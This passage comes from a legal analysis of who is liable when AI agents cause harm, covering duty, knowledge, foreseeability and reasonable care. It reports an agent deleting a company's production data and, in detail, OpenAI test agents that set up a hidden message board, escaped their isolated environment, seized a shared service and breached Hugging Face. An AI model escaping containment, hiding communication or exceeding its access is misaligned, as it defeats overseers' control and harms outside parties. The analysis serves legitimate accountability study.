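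Cursor's responsibility depends on whether the agent needed a person's approval before running commands. Crane does not say, though he does say that PocketOS had written explicit safety rules for the agent. If PocketOS had switched approval off, Cursor's promises count for much less, but if approval was on and failed, Cursor may have been the last party able to stop the deletion.

Least is known about Anthropic. Crane left the model's role to a later article. A model that deletes data nobody asked it to delete has behaved badly, but that alone does not show that its developer was careless. The assessor would need to know how Anthropic had tested for such behaviour and what it had told Cursor.

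Each company owed its obligations mainly to its own customer. A rental firm would therefore normally claim against PocketOS, which would try to recover the money from Railway and Cursor under whatever terms it had accepted. PocketOS, which describes itself as a small business, would bear any loss it could not recover.

### The deployer cannot blame the machine

Crane wrote that the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative". This may be accurate, but it has had little success as a legal defence so far.

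The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

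The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling him a service, so it had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate. Rivers found that it had not, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

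Lawyers cite *Moffatt* far more confidently than they should. It was decided by a tribunal, not a court, as Business Law Today points out. Moffatt represented himself, an employee represented Air Canada, and the airline never explained why it thought it was not liable. It also gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the decision gives little guidance on how much checking would have been enough. The chatbot only produced text, so *Moffatt* is at best an analogy for an agent that deletes records. Its reasoning about responsibility is still sound, and a better-prepared airline would probably have lost on that point too.

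California has since enacted a similar rule. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, took effect on January 1, 2026. In civil cases, it bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm.

Under the statute, a defendant can still use any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can present evidence that another person or entity was at fault. Amendments of September 2, 2025 clarified the bill's effect on these defences. The statute does not create a new duty or make anyone automatically liable, and a claimant must still prove negligence in the ordinary way. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes the ban as "narrow but targeted".

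If a rental firm sued PocketOS in California, PocketOS could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. It could argue that Railway was at fault for not delaying the deletion, or that no reasonable company would have expected an agent on a testing job to use a credential meant for web domains. The second argument is about foreseeability, but it relies on much the same facts as the forbidden defence, so judges will have to decide how to distinguish them.

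The statute's wording may not ban infrastructure providers from blaming the AI. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI", which Railway had not developed, modified or used in the incident. Railway could therefore probably keep blaming the agent, but this would help it little, because the claimant's complaint against Railway would concern the company's own tokens and deletion delay.

### Reaching the vendor behind the deployer

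These rules apply mostly to companies that use AI to deal with their own customers. A vendor may reply that it only supplied the software and that the company using it made the decisions. Workday, which sells software for managing staff and recruitment, made this argument to a federal court in California. In 2024 the court declined to dismiss the case on that ground.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and received only rejections. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination. The court dismissed his first complaint but let him amend it. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of the amended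 complaint to go forward.

Lin's reasoning depends on the older legal sense of "agent", someone who acts on another's behalf. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had handed it the traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. If so, Workday itself could be liable as the employers' agent. Lin distinguished this from software that applies an employer's criteria by rote.

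She tested the argument with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew what the tool was doing. In that case, unless the vendor could be liable, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

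Lin decided only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim. She rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency and found that he had not adequately alleged intentional discrimination. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join a collective age-discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to reverse that approval and refuse a wider class action, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. Workday says that recruiters made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those who joined. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

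Negligence law has no clause about "any agent", so *Mobley* would not make Cursor liable to a car rental firm. But an assessor can use Lin's distinction to map duties, by asking whether the vendor's product carried out the deployer's existing choices or made its own. At PocketOS the deployer had not chosen to delete anything, which makes it harder for the agent's developer to claim that it merely supplied a tool.

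### When the nearest person gets the blame

When the AI was removed from the list of culprits, the mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues often moved its share of the blame to the user or the victim. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already described a similar pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure of an automated system over which they had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

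One of Elish's examples is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, who had misread the state of the reactor. But a control room light had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Because of automation, the pilots had less practice at flying by hand, and they had to take over when doing so was especially difficult.

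In an agent incident, the nearest human is usually the engineer who started the session, approved the command or created the credential. The log names that engineer but not the product manager who decided not to delay deletions. To avoid blaming the engineer just because the log names them, the assessor should check what they could see, whether they had the authority and skill to intervene, and how much time they had. Nobody could have noticed and stopped the PocketOS deletion within nine seconds. Any realistic chance of human control came earlier, when people chose the credential, the approval settings and the backups.

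An approval button does not prove that a person was in control. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and describes a deletion as "cleaning up storage", the person who clicks "yes" has little more control than someone who was never asked.

Any party can abuse this idea by presenting itself as the helpless human in the middle. Crane's account of the token fits Elish's pattern fairly well, since Railway admits that its setup process steered users towards too much access. The backups fit it badly, because PocketOS had months to arrange another copy and needed nobody's permission.

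### Dividing a $200,000 loss

No formula turns the four answers into percentages of fault. Juries weigh the answers and pick figures. An assessor does better to give a range with reasons than a falsely exact number. How much each party then pays depends on the rule for sharing liability and on who can pay.

The figures in this example are invented and are not estimates for PocketOS. An agent destroys booking data, and the deployer's blameless customers lose $200,000. A jury assigns 50% of the fault to the deployer, 30% to the infrastructure provider and 20% to the agent's developer. All three owed the customers a duty, and no contract limits their liability. The deployer is insolvent and pays nothing.

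| | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (insolvent) | 50% | $0 of the $100,000 it owes | $0 |
| Infrastructure provider | 30% | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Agent's developer | 20% | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Customers receive | | $100,000 | $200,000 |

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the customers bear the deployer's missing $100,000. Under joint and several liability, they may collect the full $200,000 from either solvent defendant. If they collect it from the infrastructure provider, the provider can then seek a contribution from the developer. Assuming the two share the missing $100,000 in proportion to their fault, 30 to 20, as in the table, the provider's bill rises by $60,000 and the developer's by $40,000. If the law did not divide the shortfall this way, the provider could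 recover only the developer's own $40,000 and would pay $160,000 for 30% of the fault.

The choice of rule matters less when the insolvent party's share is small. If the developer were the insolvent party, several liability would cost the customers only $40,000. California uses joint and several liability for economic losses and several liability for harms such as pain and distress, so a claim over lost bookings would normally fall under joint and several liability, which is better for the victim.

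If the $200,000 is instead the deployer's own loss and it sues the other two, its 50% share of the fault means it can recover at most $100,000. California would allow that, but some states bar a claimant who bears half the fault or more. In those states, the deployer would recover $102,000 if the jury put its share at 49%, but nothing at 50%.

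## What the organisation knew and could have foreseen

A duty of care covers only harm that a reasonable party would have anticipated. Once the assessor knows who owed a duty, they must find out what each party knew, and when.

### Actual and constructive knowledge

A party has actual knowledge of a fact when it is aware of it. At the dental-software company, an engineer who opens the dashboard and sees twelve deletions has actual knowledge of them. Constructive knowledge is knowledge the law attributes to a party because reasonable attention would have revealed the fact. The automatic email about those deletions sat unread in a shared mailbox, but if checking the mailbox was somebody's job, the company may have constructive knowledge of the email.

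Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable party, with the information available at the time, would have anticipated that kind of harm. A company can know exactly what an agent's credential allows and never consider that the agent might delete something. It may still be negligent if a reasonable company would have considered it.

These distinctions limit how serious a finding the evidence can support. Recklessness requires actual knowledge of the risk, but for ordinary negligence it may be enough that the organisation received a warning somebody should have read.

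### The kind of harm and the route to it

Courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable and do not require anyone to have foreseen how it would come about. Defendants will say, correctly, that nobody can predict an agent's behaviour in detail, but this test weakens that defence.

Two older cases show what must be foreseeable for a defendant to be liable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The explosion was not foreseeable, but a child burning himself on a lamp was, and the House of Lords held that this was enough. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship leaked oil into Sydney Harbour, and sparks from welding later ignited the oil. The trial judge had found that the defendants could not reasonably have known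 that the oil would burn on water, so the Privy Council held that they were not liable for the fire, even though some fouling of the wharf was foreseeable.

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends a good deal on how one describes its "kind". In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a factory worker knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a man nearby. The English Court of Appeal accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different danger, so the injured man lost. That is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*. An assessor of an agent failure could likewise reach either answer by choosing the description, since "a computer problem" is always foreseeable and "a coordinated intrusion by 700 agents" almost never is.

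When judging whether a harm was foreseeable, it is best to describe the harm in terms of the risk that made the conduct careless. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits liability in roughly this way. If a company cuts its agents off from the internet to stop them interfering with outsiders, then interference with outsiders is the relevant kind of harm, whichever flaw the agents use.

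In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to agents, arguing that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so a deployer cannot rely on it to deny foreseeability. That is right, but unpredictability alone doesn't identify a kind of harm. The deployer also has to look at what the agent could access. An agent that can only read a calendar might leak appointments in surprising ways, but that doesn't make an emptied bank account foreseeable.

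### When one team knows and another decides

A company knows things through its staff, who may not talk to one another. The leading American case on this problem is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* According to LexPlug's summary of the case, a customer named James McDonough made 31 large cash withdrawals at one branch between May 1983 and July 1984, each time using several cheques for less than $10,000 each. The law required the bank to report a cash withdrawal above $10,000, even one split between cheques, and it had not done so.

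In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the First Circuit upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report withdrawals. Prosecutors had to prove that the bank knew what it was doing, and the trial judge told jurors that its knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If a teller knew about the withdrawals and somebody in another office knew the reporting rule, the bank counted as knowing both. Prosecutors also had to prove that the bank acted wilfully, which jurors could infer from what an employee had done or from the bank's flagrant indifference to its obligations.

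Critics object that pooling employees' knowledge can produce a guilty mind that nobody had. Two employees who each know half of something may both be innocent, and critics find it odd to call their employer guilty because it employs both. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) that lawyers had read far too much into the case, which they saw as one about deliberate blindness. Some later courts have been wary too. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to let the government pool what separate employees knew to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. The judges thought this would punish a company for a loose form of constructive knowledge.

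A practical argument for the doctrine is that, without it, a company could protect itself by keeping its teams ignorant of one another, just as an engineer could avoid being found reckless by not looking at a credential.

In a negligence case, the assessor can ask whether a reasonable organisation would have passed the information on, without settling the dispute over whether to add together what different employees knew. Failing to connect two warnings is itself conduct that can fall below the standard of care. For recklessness, the assessor should be stricter and look for at least one person with a say in the decision who understood the risk.

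### What OpenAI knew, date by date

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raises this problem on a larger scale. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. The agents could still get software packages through a shared internal service. From May, agents in training used that service to leave messages for one another and, later, to reach the internet.

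The chronology below comes mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, 2026. The last column suggests what a reasonable organisation would have inferred and done on each date, using only the information available then.

| Date | What happened | Who knew at the time | Reasonable inference and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission and exchanged messages | An internal team, which observed instances of both | The isolation has failed at least once. Tell security, find out how, and check other runs |
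| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and an improvised message board | The responders and the on-call staff, who advised that the run did not have to stop | The agents are working outside their task. Pause the run, or have someone senior decide within hours, and ask whether anyone has seen this before |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service | The responders and their leaders, who were not aware of the message board | The agents have defeated a control. Suspect the other controls too, and collect all earlier reports |
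| July 5–6 | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known flaw, rebuilt the service and told its vendor | The security team and the vendor | The known flaw is closed, but agents that found one may find another. Watch the rebuilt service closely |
| July 7 | The security tests resumed | Whoever approved the restart | Restart only with live monitoring and a quick way to stop |
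| July 8–13 | Agents regained internet access on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13 | Nobody at OpenAI | With monitoring in place, stop the tests at the first unauthorised connection |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later | The responders, who saw no link to Hugging Face yet | Agents are loose in internal systems. Stop first, then investigate |
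| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, made the connection and informed Hugging Face | Both companies | Tell the victim at once, as OpenAI did |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. OpenAI's link to the attack emerged on July 20, when it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them because of the attack.

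The July 17 inquiry shows that nobody involved in it suspected OpenAI's own agents, which counts against any theory that the company was hiding what it knew that week. But OpenAI had dealt with an administrator-level compromise by its agents twelve days earlier, and someone who knew the full history might have thought to check the company's own logs.

Nobody seems to have had the full history. The late-May team had seen messages and unauthorised internet access, the June 27 responders had seen messages and movement through the network, and the July 5 responders had found the compromise. If their knowledge is added together, as in the bank case, OpenAI knew before the restart that agents under test could communicate, reach the internet and take over a shared service. Under the stricter approach, the assessor has to find out what the person who approved the restart knew, but OpenAI has not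 named that person or described the decision.

On June 11, about two weeks after the internal team's observation, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model that could use the same shared service and benefit from messages that earlier models had left. The date comes from a conference talk by OpenAI staff, which Willison (2026) turned into a chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. A report that reached the people running that training would have given them a reason to close the service first.

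### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment, and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the shared service. It also says that when it restarted the tests in July, it did not yet understand the wider implications of the message board and the internet access. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. The early signals look clearer with hindsight.

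The fact that the flaws were unknown mostly bears on whether OpenAI could have foreseen how the harm would happen. OpenAI writes that its network controls were meant to address risks such as uncontrolled outbound activity and the use of prohibited destinations, so it had foreseen this kind of harm well enough to build defences against it. ExploitGym also measures whether models can discover and exploit flaws, so it would be strange to treat their success as unimaginable. The unknown flaws may still help OpenAI on the separate question of whether its defences were reasonable, since it could not repair flaws that nobody had found.

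The leaders' lack of knowledge is a better defence to recklessness than to negligence. If they really were unaware of the message board, they did not consciously disregard what it implied. But other people in the company had seen it in late May and again on June 27. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published with the technical report, OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

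The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the post says they "should have". "Could" means only that a better outcome was possible, whereas "should" is close to an admission that a reasonable company would have reacted. A claimant's lawyer will quote the post, but a court would not have to read it as a confession, because both sentences mention the benefit of hindsight.

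### The case that the warnings were enough

Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called OpenAI's failure "nothing short of negligence". He argued that its security team clearly knew agents were exploiting the shared service, yet did not add the monitoring needed to catch them doing it again. This is a professional opinion, not a legal finding, but the argument is good because it doesn't require OpenAI to have predicted the second flaw, only to have watched for another attempt after the agents had broken through once.

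OpenAI's own account supports him on the facts. The company had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it also says it improved its monitoring techniques during the investigation, using what it had learned about the incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of what the monitors available in June would have caught.

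In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May 13. He told Reuters that catching this could have prevented the July attack, and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called it a "clear warning sign" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May 13 event in its technical report, though researchers thought the probing went further than the report described. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers found evidence that the probing was part of the July attack.

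The May 13 warning is weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew than it appears, because nobody received it and so it gave nobody actual knowledge. It counts as constructive knowledge only if reasonable monitoring would have caught it at the time. The late May observation is less dramatic but more useful to an assessor, because people at OpenAI made it.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape, which covers both signs it knew about and signs it failed to notice. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, a nonprofit's separate suit alleges that the company did know. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues cannot settle whether it knew, because it did not cover how OpenAI handled the warnings.

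The decision of June 27 is harder to judge than the restart of July 7. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so an alert about hostile activity may have looked like normal test behaviour. OpenAI gives no reason for the on-call advice. An assessor should not call the decision negligent without seeing the ticket and the instructions for stopping a run, and having some idea of how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless.

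By July 7 this excuse no longer applied. Responders knew that agents had taken control of a service that was not their target, and they had time to ask what other teams had seen. The evidence points fairly strongly towards negligence, unless OpenAI's records show that someone did ask or that the restart had safeguards the company has not described. The harm was foreseeable if OpenAI could have expected harm to some outside system, even if it could not have predicted that Hugging Face would be the target.

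### How much an outcome changes the judgment

Readers of this chronology already know the outcome, which can make it seem more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias is well documented, and it affects even people who are trying hard to be fair.

*Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reports the classic experiments on hindsight. In the first, students read a passage about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and rated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group did not learn the result, while each of the other groups read that a different outcome had happened. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a chance of about 34%, compared with 57% among those who had read that the British won. Students who read that one of the other outcomes had happened also rated that outcome as likelier than the group that did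 not know the result.

Learning from an outcome can be rational, since likely things happen more often than unlikely ones. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the result, but their estimates still leaned towards the outcome they had been given.

Hindsight also distorts memory. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened. After an agent incident, an engineer who says "I always thought this would go wrong" may be sincere but mistaken, so a message from before the incident is better evidence than an interview after it.

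In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects findings of negligence. The foresight group saw evidence in an administrative hearing before any flood and decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding at a drawbridge. The hindsight group saw parallel evidence in a trial, after a flood had damaged a property, and decided whether the city had been negligent. Under the standard given to both groups, the precaution was worth its cost if the chance of a flood in a given year was above 10%.

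Only 24% of the foresight group wanted the city to take the precaution, but 57% of the hindsight group, who knew about the flood, found the city negligent for not taking it. Some of the gap could be due to the courtroom setting, or to sympathy for the owner of the flooded property. But the hindsight group also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, which suggests that knowing the outcome had changed how they saw the risk.

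Before deciding, a third group read a warning about hindsight and a suggestion to consider how things might have turned out differently. Their verdicts did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary hindsight group. Beginning a report by promising to avoid hindsight therefore probably does little to reduce an assessor's bias.

Press coverage of the OpenAI reports shows the same drift on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that the signals could have led to an earlier response. The Next Web made a stronger claim in its headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An earlier response might have prevented the breach, but it might also have fixed one flaw and left the agents to find another, as happened after July 5.

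### Working from the record of the day

Limiting what reviewers see is more promising than asking them to think harder. For each decision, the assessor can make a file containing only what the decision-maker had or could easily have obtained at the time. The file for OpenAI's decision on June 27 would leave out any mention of Hugging Face. It would include the alert, the responders' notes, the rules for stopping a run and, if a quick question would have turned it up, the late-May observation.

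Experienced responders who do not know the outcome should then read the file and say what they would have done. They may recognise a famous incident, so the assessor can change the names and details. It also helps to include several alerts from the same month that came to nothing. If the responders stop the June 27 run and let the others continue, the warning stood out. If they stop everything or nothing, the on-call decision looks more ordinary.

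When no such reader is available, the assessor can write down how the decision might have turned out well, which takes more effort than reading a general warning. In a 1977 study, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found that the bias shrank but did not vanish when people had to explain how the opposite result could have happened. On July 7, the rebuilt service might have held and the tests might have finished without trouble. Someone at OpenAI presumably expected that, and the assessor can then ask what evidence they had for it.

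The file must include what a reasonable person in the decision-maker's job would have asked for, as well as what the decision-maker had actually read. Otherwise, managers could avoid blame by reading nothing. The assessor can also rely on a warning written before the event without judging in hindsight. If a member of the late-May team had written that the agents would end up in another company's systems, the assessor could quote the message without discounting it.

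### What others should foresee after a public incident

A company can also learn of a risk from somebody else's accident. Blycha and colleagues cite published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions. They argue that a deployer therefore "knows or ought to know" of the risk of such harm. A broad duty supports their proposal for a registry and legal controls for agents, but their argument does not depend on that proposal.

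If the dental-software company had lost its records in March 2026, it could have argued, with some hope of success, that a small firm would not expect a tidying job to end in mass deletion. In June, that argument would have been much weaker, because the deletion at PocketOS in April had made national news and had also begun with a routine task and an over-broad credential. This would be true even if the company had not read about PocketOS. A reasonable business that gives an agent access to live customer data would be expected to follow the main news about such agents, or to pay someone who does.

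After the attack on Hugging Face, organisations that test powerful agents could foresee that an agent might escape a test and break into real systems. OpenAI's technical report warns that agents can share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look harmless individually. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, in the weeks after the breach, that their models had broken into real systems during tests. A developer whose agents escape from a test in December 2026 can hardly call the escape unforeseeable. It could still argue that its precautions were reasonable, because foreseeing a harm does not make a party liable for failing to prevent it.

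The assessor should also compare the date of the decision with the date the earlier incident was published, and allow some time for the news to reach the people concerned. Nobody outside OpenAI could have learned from its late-May observation before August, because OpenAI had not published it. An earlier incident counts as a warning only if it resembles the later one in the respects that mattered. A clinic whose agent drafts appointment reminders but cannot send them is not on notice of an attack on other companies, because its agent has little in common with hundreds of agents in a hacking test.

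Blycha and colleagues extend the argument to agents that employees use without permission. They say such use is now so common that directors ought to know about the resulting harm, whether or not they have heard of it. This is fair for a large company that has never asked its staff about such use, but harsher on one that banned unapproved agents, checked for them and missed one, since constructive knowledge covers only what reasonable attention would have revealed.

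## Whether reasonable care was taken

To decide whether a company took reasonable care to prevent a harm it could have foreseen, the assessor has to name the missing precaution, because nobody can test a finding that the company "should have been more careful". If the finding is that the company should have given its agent a credential without deletion rights, the assessor can ask how burdensome that would have been and what it would have prevented.

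### The Hand formula

The usual starting point in American law is *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about a barge in New York Harbor. On January 4, 1944, men from a tug adjusted the lines holding a row of barges to a pier, and the barges broke loose soon afterwards. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence. The appeals judge Learned Hand (1947) had to decide whether the owner shared the blame for leaving the barge unattended.

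Hand made the owner's duty depend on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Judge Learned Hand applied his formula without numbers. He noted that crews were constantly moving barges in a crowded wartime harbour, in haste and on short January days, so somebody should have been aboard during working hours. He left open whether somebody also had to be aboard at night, since a barge must not be her attendant's "prison". The barge's owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

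For an AI agent, the burden of a precaution includes engineers' time, delay, and any useful work the agent can no longer do. The loss includes harm to outsiders, so a company that counts only its own losses will take too few precautions. The probability of harm is the one a reasonable company would have estimated beforehand.

### Three precautions for one agent

Suppose the dental-software company runs its agent every week for a year to merge duplicate records. All the figures here are invented. With no safeguards, there is a 5% chance that the agent will wipe out genuine records on a large scale during the year, at a cost of $600,000 to the company and its clinics. The expected loss is therefore $30,000. The company could take three precautions:

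- A narrowly scoped credential costs $1,500 in staff time and cuts the chance of a mass deletion by four fifths, from 5% to 1%.
- Separate backups with another provider cost $4,000 a year. They make a deletion no less likely, but they reduce the loss from $600,000 to $100,000.
- Human approval of destructive actions takes about $3,000 of a colleague's time a year and stops half of the bad deletions.

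Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the assessor should compare the burden of each with how much it reduces the expected loss. The credential lowers the chance of a $600,000 loss by four percentage points, which saves an expected $24,000. Once it is in place, the remaining chance of a loss is 1%, and backups make that loss $500,000 smaller, which saves $5,000. With both in place, approval lowers the chance of the remaining $100,000 loss from 1% to 0.5%, which saves $500.

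The 5% is a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. In the table, P is the chance before the company takes any precaution, and bold type marks savings that exceed the burden.

| Precaution, added in this order | Burden | Saving if P is 0.5% | Saving if P is 5% | Saving if P is 50% | Break-even P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credential | $1,500 | **$2,400** | **$24,000** | **$240,000** | 0.31% |
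| Separate backups | $4,000 | $500 | **$5,000** | **$50,000** | 4% |
| Human approval | $3,000 | $50 | $500 | **$5,000** | 30% |

The credential is worth its cost in every column, so an assessor can call its absence negligent without deciding the value of P. For backups and approval, the verdict depends on P, but it is easier to judge whether P was above or below the break-even figure than to estimate it exactly. Backups break even at 4%, so the case for them is thin if P was 5%. The trial in which the agent deleted twelve genuine records would greatly strengthen that case, because a company that knew the result could hardly go on treating P as 0.5%.

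A company that could not choose between the three values of P, and thought them equally likely, should have used their average, 18.5%, rather than the middle value. At 18.5% the verdicts are the same as at 5%, but the case for backups is no longer close.

The savings also depend on which safeguards the company already had. If P is 5% and there are no other safeguards, approval alone saves $15,000, five times its burden. A company that took no precautions therefore can't excuse the lack of approval by arguing that a better-protected company could have done without it. The table also undervalues backups, which protect against failed disks, fires and human mistakes as well.

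Companies may be reluctant to write such calculations down. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), which *Operational Agency* cites, Ford's internal cost-benefit analyses served as evidence that the company knew about the risks of the Pinto's fuel system. An assessor who finds such a calculation can use it as evidence of knowledge but shouldn't treat the arithmetic itself as misconduct, because a company that never weighed the risk took less care than one that did.

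### Common practice is not a defence

Companies often defend themselves by saying they did what everyone else in the business was doing. Hand (1932) dealt with a similar argument in *The Tj Hooper*. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Radio forecasts would have persuaded prudent masters to shelter on the way. The only radios aboard were the masters' own, and those weren't working. Only one coastal towing company supplied its tugs with radios.

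Hand held the tugs liable. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it was the only way for a crew to get warning of some dangers.

Strictly, Hand had no custom to overrule, because some tugs had radios and others did not. He added that when some have thought a device necessary, they were right and the others were too slack. That goes rather far, since it would let one unusually cautious firm set the standard for everyone. It is safer to treat that firm's practice as proof that the precaution was available, and then weigh the cost of the precaution against the risk.

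Common practice can therefore be evidence for or against a deployer. A deployer that falls below it will struggle to explain why, while one that follows it has a good argument but not a complete defence. Even if most small firms gave their agents administrator rights, issuing a narrower credential would still be a small burden. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex can already ask for permission before certain actions. A company that uses such a product and turns the approvals off cannot argue that they were unavailable.

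### Guidance and standards as benchmarks

The main official benchmark for reasonable care in deploying agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on May 1. In its summary, the Directorate advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks and control their privileges strictly. The guidance also calls for human approval of high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. On July 24, 2026, the Directorate repeated the advice on permissions and approval and recommended continuous monitoring, logging and adversarial testing. Singapore's 2026 framework for agents is another possible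 benchmark.

The American equivalent is not ready. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls, and is adapting it for AI in a series of "overlays". It released a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline covering predictive AI in January 2026. But NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on October 20, 2026, still lists the overlays for single agents and groups of agents as proposals. (The new name follows a September 2026 executive order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) For now, an assessor can cite the general catalogue but not an agent overlay.

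Older standards already include many of the relevant precautions. ISO 27001, SOC 2 and version 8 of the CIS Controls cover accounts, passwords and access, whether or not an AI system is involved. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 and ISO/IEC 42001, both from 2023, cover how an organisation manages AI risks. *Operational Agency* argues that a developer's documented adherence to the NIST framework could be powerful evidence of reasonable design, though Hand's warning that a whole trade may be slow to adopt precautions applies to standards as well.

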